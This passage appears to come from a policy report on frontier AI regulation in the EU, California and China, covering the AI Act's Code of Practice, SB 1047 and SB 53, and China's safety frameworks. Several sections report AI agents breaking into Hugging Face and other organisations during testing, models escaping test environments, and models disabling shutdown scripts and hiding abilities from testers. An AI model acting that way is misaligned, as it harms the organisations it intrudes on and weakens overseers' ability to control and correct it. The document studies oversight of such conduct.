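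The experts published three drafts before the final text. The first, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. In the third, in March 2025, only four remained compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that the chairs were making the protection of fundamental rights optional. In February, Britain had told its institute to stop working on bias. Both Britain and the EU kept their focus on catastrophic risks while giving less priority to social harms, perhaps because catastrophic risks are easier to present as a matter of national security.

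The final version, published in July 2025, keeps the four compulsory risks but also requires companies to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Companies that follow it write a risk-management framework, evaluate each model against that framework and send the AI Office a report when they release the model. They must normally involve outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified people. They must report the most urgent incidents, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within two days.

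The company must not release a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, but it sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The rules do not include the thresholds that governments failed to agree on after the Seoul summit.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. Aleph Alpha also signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

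### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

On July 3, 2025, a week before the final Code came out, more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in applying the Act. In November the Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the original rules would have applied.

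The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. It barely changed the duties for general-purpose models.

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Banned uses | In force since February 2025; bans on AI that makes sexual images without consent or child abuse material joined them on December 2, 2026 |
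| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2, 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | In force since August 2026, and since December 2, 2026 for older systems |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 |
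| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Postponed to August 2, 2028 |

The rules on high-risk uses, the Commission's original idea, therefore do not yet apply, while the chapter on general-purpose models, which France, Germany and Italy wanted to remove, is in force. The Omnibus strengthened the AI Office by giving it sole charge of most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. Officials can inspect a company's premises in the EU when overseeing those systems. The Omnibus also ended the Commission's power to give the Code general legal force through a separate act.

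### The first cases

The European Commission says it prefers to begin with private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and to use its formal powers if those fail. The powers took effect on August 2, 2026, just after AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing.

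The AI Office had few people to deal with this. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, has long studied catastrophic risk at Cambridge. On October 9, the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and AI that improves itself (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

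The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

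According to Constantin (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. By October 9 it had sent both companies requests about the incidents. In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). An open letter from three nonprofits urged the EU to build its own means of checking developers' claims, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026).

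No developer of a general-purpose model had faced formal proceedings or a fine under these rules by December 6. Bloomberg had reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly starting in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

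The Commission could still lose, because the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers therefore doubt that the Act applies. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Under the preamble, developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, which gives this argument some support. If the companies' reading prevails, the EU will have little control over what a developer does with a model before releasing it, the same gap that British MPs identified in November.

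## California, 2024–2026: a vetoed bill, an expert report and a second bill

Many of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, so its legislators have more direct power over them than ministers in London or Brussels. In August 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a disclosure law. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills, which makes them unusually easy to compare.

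### What SB 1047 would have required

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, while Biden's executive order was in force, and used the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. It would have made anyone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) legally responsible for the result if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

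Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and write a safety protocol stating the conditions for one. A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies on other people's computers. The state could not order a shutdown itself, though its attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

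The developer then had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally for anything beyond training and testing. This was weaker than licensing because the company assessed the risk itself and needed no approval, though a court could later decide that it had judged wrongly.

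The bill would also have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. The attorney general could also sue for damages.

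### Who fought over it

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that promote it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. The first is the lobbying arm of a nonprofit that had organised a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener accepted several, the company's chief executive wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

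OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and eight other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate these risks and that a state law might drive companies away. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based, and that Congress had passed nothing similar.

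The more serious argument concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in August 2024 that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models, and would hurt the universities and start-ups that rely on open ones. The shutdown clause did not apply to downloaded copies, but the ban on release covered the risk from copies that others had modified. A company such as Meta would therefore have had to predict what strangers might do with its weights. The bill's supporters could answer that developers must assess this risk before release because nobody can recall published weights. Li was right that the bill would hurt open development, but a bill that ignored modified copies would have missed one of the main ways a dangerous model could spread.

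The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted most of the case for acting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe and disagreed with people who thought the state had no role. He gave three main reasons for the veto.

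Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous. The bill did have this gap. A state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, but the $100 million cost requirement could change only with inflation, so the agency could not have extended the bill to cheap models. The obvious remedy was to widen the bill, but Newsom did not ask for that, and the law he signed in 2025 has the same compute threshold.

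He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions", whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument about the EU's AI Act. This reasoning suits risks such as biased hiring but not the harms in SB 1047, since a model that can help somebody make a pathogen is dangerous even if most customers use it to write emails.

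Newsom's strongest reason was his third, that rules should rest on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. The evidence in 2024 was thin, and RAND's experiment on biological attacks had not strengthened it. But Newsom also pointed to the federal AI Safety Institute as a source of guidance, and less than four months later Trump revoked the executive order that had shaped the institute's work.

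Supporters of SB 1047 thought Newsom had exaggerated its demands. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That summary understates the bill's ban on release and better describes the law that came next.

Newsom began the argument in his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month, he had said publicly that he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers. The industry's objections may well have influenced him more than the size of the models did.

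### The expert report

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state write better rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Three people led the group: Li, who had campaigned against SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They published a draft report for comment in March 2025 and the final version in June.

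*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on published research, historical cases and modelling, and describes its approach as "trust but verify". It takes no position on any particular bill. One of its cases is the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer. The report concludes that governments should make AI developers disclose their own risk assessments, because developers know the most about their models.

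The group made several other recommendations:

- Policymakers should concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what existing tools such as search engines already allow.
- Developers should have to report incidents, and users should be able to.
- Independent outsiders should assess models.
- The law should protect whistleblowers.
- Legislators should not rely on one fixed threshold, and should provide ways to change both the numbers and what they measure.

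SB 1047 had contained versions of nearly all these ideas. The group's main contribution was probably political, because a prominent critic of the first bill had now endorsed state regulation of frontier developers in a report the governor had commissioned. The evidence had also grown by the time of the final version. In a statement included in a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Wiener quoted the group's concern about "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control".

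### The two bills side by side

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, at first covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. In July 2025 he added duties based on the working group's recommendations. The final version was weaker than the July version. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the amendments legislators made "to address opposition concerns".

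| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; the main duties fall only on those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Changing the threshold | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology starting in 2027 |
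| Safety plan | Publish and follow it, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish and follow it; no standard it must meet |
| Release | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed; the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the developer states how far outsiders were involved |
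| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents |
| Computing clusters | Operators identify customers and can cut them off | No requirement |
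| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None |

The July version would have required independent audits from 2030, protected contractors and made companies publish their assessments of risk from models used internally. Companies now send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. The September amendments also lowered the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late changes to the whistleblower clause weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had sought.

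SB 53 improves on the earlier bill in some ways. Its revenue threshold exempts small companies from the heavier duties, and members of the public can report incidents. If the federal government adopts an equally strict standard, the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with it in place of the state's own, so that companies don't have to follow two sets of rules.

### Better designed, or less demanding?

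The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), nearly the same as for SB 1047. The outcome differed because Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53.

Better design does not seem to explain why Governor Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing the earlier bill. SB 53 meets only one of the objections in his veto message, by following a report on the evidence. It still leaves out smaller models and takes no account of whether a model works in a high-risk setting. The clauses dropped from the earlier bill were largely ones the industry had fought: the ban on release, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the large fines. Most big developers already published safety frameworks, so the new duties added little to what they were doing. Anthropic endorsed the bill, but several trade groups still opposed it or wanted further changes.

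With Biden's order gone, Newsom could also no longer expect much from Washington. But the second bill seems to have succeeded mainly because it required less than the first, and the working group's report largely determined which requirements remained. The experts' influence had limits, since legislators dropped independent audits once companies objected. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quotes Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

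New York went through much the same process with one bill. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) compares it with SB 53, whose backers had made more concessions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along California's lines. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a small oversight office, with the law's duties to begin in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency is the right starting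 point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, including the second bill California was preparing. The San Francisco Public Press article *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers* describes how technology companies had lobbied hard for federal protection from state rules. Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal money for states, but Republican governors and child-safety campaigners objected, and on July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The vote reflected support for state laws on subjects such as children and fraud more than concern about catastrophe.

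Trump tried again on December 11, 2025, with an executive order. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considered burdensome, and asked officials to draft a federal replacement. Governor Newsom replied in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) that the president and his AI adviser were "running a con".

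Only an act of Congress or a court ruling can cancel a state law, so the immediate effect of the president's order was to put pressure on California. The state did not give way. In March 2026 Newsom signed an order on state purchasing that, according to The American Bazaar, lets California assess for itself any company that the federal government labels a supply-chain risk, as it had recently labelled Anthropic. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the Justice Department's task force was still targeting California's laws in November. SB 53 remained in force, and the federal bills of 2026 reopened the question of whether Congress should replace it.

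The threat of federal pre-emption may have helped keep state laws modest and similar, because conflicting state rules were the industry's best argument for pre-emption. The threat also made SB 53 more important than its contents alone would have, because Congress might use it as a model for a federal law.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It had room to improve incident reporting, since a Stanford group had recently found that only three of 13 AI companies regularly reported incidents (CalMatters, 2025). The law's first serious test came that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but the law did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026). Wiener called the omission a mistake.

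The reason is the definition of a critical safety incident. It includes loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, and deception by a model only if the deception defeats the developer's own controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. The July 2025 draft also included loss of control that damaged property, but legislators removed that in September.

SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in. It covered incidents without injuries if a model acted on its own, other than at a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, though lawyers could have argued about that last condition. A reporting system should catch near-misses, but SB 53's narrower definition was one of the concessions that made it easier to pass.

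In August OpenAI asked California that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted by Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The duty to publish may have worked better. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before 2026 this would have been only a broken promise, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so it might now be a violation of the law. Outsiders could spot the possible violation because OpenAI's framework was public.

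California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had meanwhile opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, calling it a public nuisance and accusing it of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could endanger the public (AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance is a far older legal claim than anything in SB 53, so California's strongest action against a developer did not depend on its new law alone.

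*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published on November 10, is the fullest study of SB 53 so far. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, meant to produce evidence for later policy. They think California needs more capacity to evaluate models, needs fuller reports on serious incidents, and needs to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over developing better AI. They also show how much the law leaves to officials, who must decide how detailed a company's framework has to be and which incident reports deserve attention first.

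Their study is more a guide to running the law than a measurement of its results. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, and Cuéllar also worked on the 2025 report, so they are assessing an approach they helped design. They write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. ARI argues that SB 53 gives the state no systematic way to do so, and that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports ARI, since legislators removed the audits. The number of incidents companies reported in the first year is not yet public, because the state's first anonymised summary is due in January 2027.

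### Back towards the first bill

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws on verification. SB 813 creates state-approved organisations that can assess AI models, though companies can choose whether to use them. In a California State Senate release, the bill's author presents it as carrying out one of the working group's main recommendations. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Moses notes that neither law requires developers to be audited.

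Newsom also ordered his officials to consider stronger measures. They published their recommendations on November 18, after consulting four outside experts, including the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should:

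- set baseline safety standards for all AI companies;
- require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
- be able to cap recursive self-improvement.

The new plan goes further than SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, which would have required companies to be able to shut down their models. The plan would let the state order them to do it. Newsom can now fairly cite dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments as the evidence he wanted in 2024. His political position has also changed. He leaves office in January, so he can recommend these powers without having to sign them into law or answer to the companies for using them.

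Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent.

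## China, 2023–2026: how loss of control entered official policy

China has no public record comparable to California's, where anyone can look up which companies opposed SB 1047 and which clauses legislators later left out of SB 53. Voters cannot remove the Communist Party, companies rarely campaign openly against a rule, and the party publishes only summaries of its leaders' discussions. Even so, loss of control over AI went from a warning by a few scientists in 2023 to a theme in a public speech by Xi Jinping, the party's leader, in July 2026, though China's binding rules have changed much less.

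### Rules about content

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI, published draft rules on generative AI. The final version took effect that August. It requires companies to ensure that their models' output respects "core socialist values" and does not encourage people to subvert the state. Before launching a chatbot that could influence public opinion, a company must assess the chatbot's security and register it with the CAC.

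In practice registration works much like a licence, but officials use it mainly to check a model's output on political topics. The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the Chinese public, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally without registering it.

The draft had covered research as well as public services, and had required output to be true and accurate. Legal scholars and companies objected during the public consultation, and the CAC softened both provisions. Specialists can therefore influence Chinese rules, at least on details, but they have not changed the rules' main purpose. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules.

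China first called for human control of AI in its diplomacy. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to remain under human control, and China then signed the Bletchley Declaration. At home, the Third Plenum, a party meeting that sets priorities for several years, adopted a resolution in July 2024 that called for a system of AI safety oversight. The same passage dealt with food safety, natural disasters and biosecurity. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official could read the resolution as an instruction to prevent runaway AI, hacking or political dissent.

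### Scientists with access

Three professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing did much to bring extreme AI risk into the Chinese discussion. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the technology company Baidu, and Xue Lan is a policy scholar who has chaired the government's expert committee on AI governance. In October 2023 all three co-wrote a paper with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, which warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems.

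They had a standing few Western campaigners have. In June 2024 Xi wrote to Yao to praise his twenty years of teaching and research in China. The letter was not about AI risk, so it is evidence of Yao's prestige rather than of Xi's agreement with him.

The professors also took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed that no AI system should seek power, or copy or improve itself without human approval. Six months later the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), which works under the CAC, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The framework's list of ethical risks includes the possibility that AI would acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The resemblance suggests that the scientists' ideas had reached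 the drafters, although both groups could have taken them from the same Western research.

The dialogues continued in Shanghai in July 2025, alongside the World AI Conference, China's largest AI gathering. The scientists again called for red lines, and Hinton discussed safety privately with Chinese officials, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Concordia AI, founded by the safety specialist Brian Tse, publishes the newsletter, tests models and runs a safety forum at the conference. AI Safety in China lists Bengio and Xue among the forum's speakers in 2026. Of the groups in this case, Concordia comes closest to Kingdon's policy entrepreneur, although it works by supplying information and contacts rather than by campaigning.

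How much these people changed policy is uncertain. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Chinese academics debate AI governance intensely but seem to have limited influence on policymaking. The standards committee is probably a better route for experts than public argument, and it also lets companies help write the standards they must follow. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attended the May 2026 meeting of the committee's AI safety group, which discussed 16 proposed standards.

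### From the Politburo to the standards committee

On April 25, 2025, the Politburo, about two dozen of the party's most senior officials, held a study session on AI. At these sessions, an expert lectures and then Xi speaks. The official summary was mostly about China's need for its own chips and software. It also reported that Xi had spoken of unprecedented risks and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable".

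The summary did not mention loss of control. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Three months later, he publicly warned at the Shanghai conference that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, according to AI Safety in China. He may have told the Politburo the same thing.

Loss of control became much more prominent that September in the committee's Framework 2.0, which added a governance principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. An appendix put human control first among the requirements for trustworthy AI and stated that people must keep the final say at critical stages. Framework 2.0 also proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and warned that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It set out a way to grade AI systems by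 their intelligence, use and scale of use.

Alibaba, Huawei and leading universities and laboratories had contributed. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the aims included protecting humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily. The drafters did this work before AI agents began breaking into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. As in Britain, officials took up the risk without waiting for a harmful incident.

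Xi himself began using the term later. At a Politburo session in January 2026, he warned of loss of control over future technologies in general. On July 17, he became the first Chinese president to open the Shanghai conference in person. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies his speech there as his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. The official English summary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), does not include the term, but reports that he wanted AI to be "always under human control".

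In September TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which repeats Xi's list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word. Technical experts had written about loss of control before Xi is known to have applied the term to AI, and his speech then gave their successors political cover to go further.

The preface warns that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, and asks whether its speed and direction might exceed human control. The document describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems to get a better score. It also calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk. But it describes innovation as the first priority, and it lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety because they can cut off China's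 supply of chips.

### What Chinese developers must do

None of the three frameworks is binding. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law professor, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may still use the latest one as a benchmark. This happened with Framework 1.0. The committee then listed the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within about a year.

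Labelling is much easier than preventing loss of control, and China has imposed no comparable duty for dangerous capabilities. Its revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new obligations for developers, according to AI Safety in China. The government did act on a different harm when it banned AI partners for minors, as described in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, wrote after Xi's speech that China still imposed only modest requirements on the underlying models. Legal scholars have since drafted AI laws, but their drafts have no official force.

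Testing has moved faster than law. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, expanded its safety benchmark. The benchmark now covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to AI Safety in China. China's counterpart to Britain's AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing institutions rather than a single testing body. Sheehan and Singer judged in late 2025 that China's evaluation of frontier risks lagged behind America's.

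Concordia's monitoring project reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

At least one Chinese company has delayed publishing a model's weights because of cybersecurity risk. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, which joined the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its old name, Zhipu AI, did so with GLM-5.3. Such delays matter more in China than elsewhere because its developers publish the weights of many of their best models. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Xi nonetheless praised open source in July. Cheap open models attract developing countries to Chinese technology, so China would lose influence as well as revenue if it restricted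 them.

### Talks with the United States

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the talks failed because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted relief from export controls on chips. That November, Biden and Xi did agree that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the two governments held no more formal discussions of AI risk for about two years after Geneva.

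China and the United States agreed to resume talks on AI when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects what Chinese advisers wanted from the talks. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed narrow ones, such as exchanges on safety testing and a way to report incidents. She worried that one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported sharing incident reports but warned that China would not be "folded passively" into rules Washington had written alone.

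Part of the Chinese case for concern came from foreign science and products. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, and pointed to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model.

In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this as the countries' first AI dialogue under Trump. Xi visited the White House on September 24. According to the Chinese account quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and repeated that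 it must stay under human control.

The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that neither government agreed to slow development. Earlier that month, China's foreign ministry had dismissed a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering". The incident channel is close to what Xiao had asked for, and it fits the expectation that rivals will first accept measures that benefit both without restraining either.

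### Sincere concern or diplomatic positioning?

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicted that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He recommended a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. There is considerable evidence that China promotes AI safety to advance its other interests. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in Washington, and in Shanghai he had asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He used the same speech to promote the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new Shanghai-based body that offers developing countries training and a say in AI governance. A reputation for responsibility helps China pursue these aims, and has so far placed little burden on Chinese developers.

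International positioning explains the standards documents less well. Sheehan and Singer concluded that Framework 2.0 was mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The CAC released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was only a week away, and China promoted a different AI initiative at the UN meetings. The party also has its own reason to worry about AI escaping human control, since the party would lose control of it too.

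According to AI Safety in China, a state-affiliated think tank has ranked loss of control from very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) similarly finds that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. The ranking is evidence against the view that Beijing is deeply alarmed, but also against the view that it only wants to impress foreigners, since it would then have little reason to let its own experts play down the danger.

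Lu observes that Chinese leaders paid more attention to safety as Chinese models approached the frontier. We would expect this under both readings, since better models are more dangerous and more foreign customers have to trust them. Most likely, many of the technical advisers are sincerely worried, and the leadership shares some of their concern and finds it diplomatically useful. China's refusal to slow down doesn't show which reading is right, because Washington refused as well.

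Binding duties to test for loss of control, or to delay a model that failed, would be better evidence of the leadership's concern, because they would slow Chinese companies down and cost them money. Even then, outsiders would not know what Zheng told the Politburo, what officials said to Hinton, or how Xi ranks loss of control against nearly thirty other risks in the committee's framework. Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders use "control" as foreign safety researchers do, or to mean something closer to political control and independence from foreign technology. The CAC could also use its registration system to hold back a dangerous model without announcing that it had done so.

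## The Trump administration, 2025–2026: from deregulation to reviewing models before release

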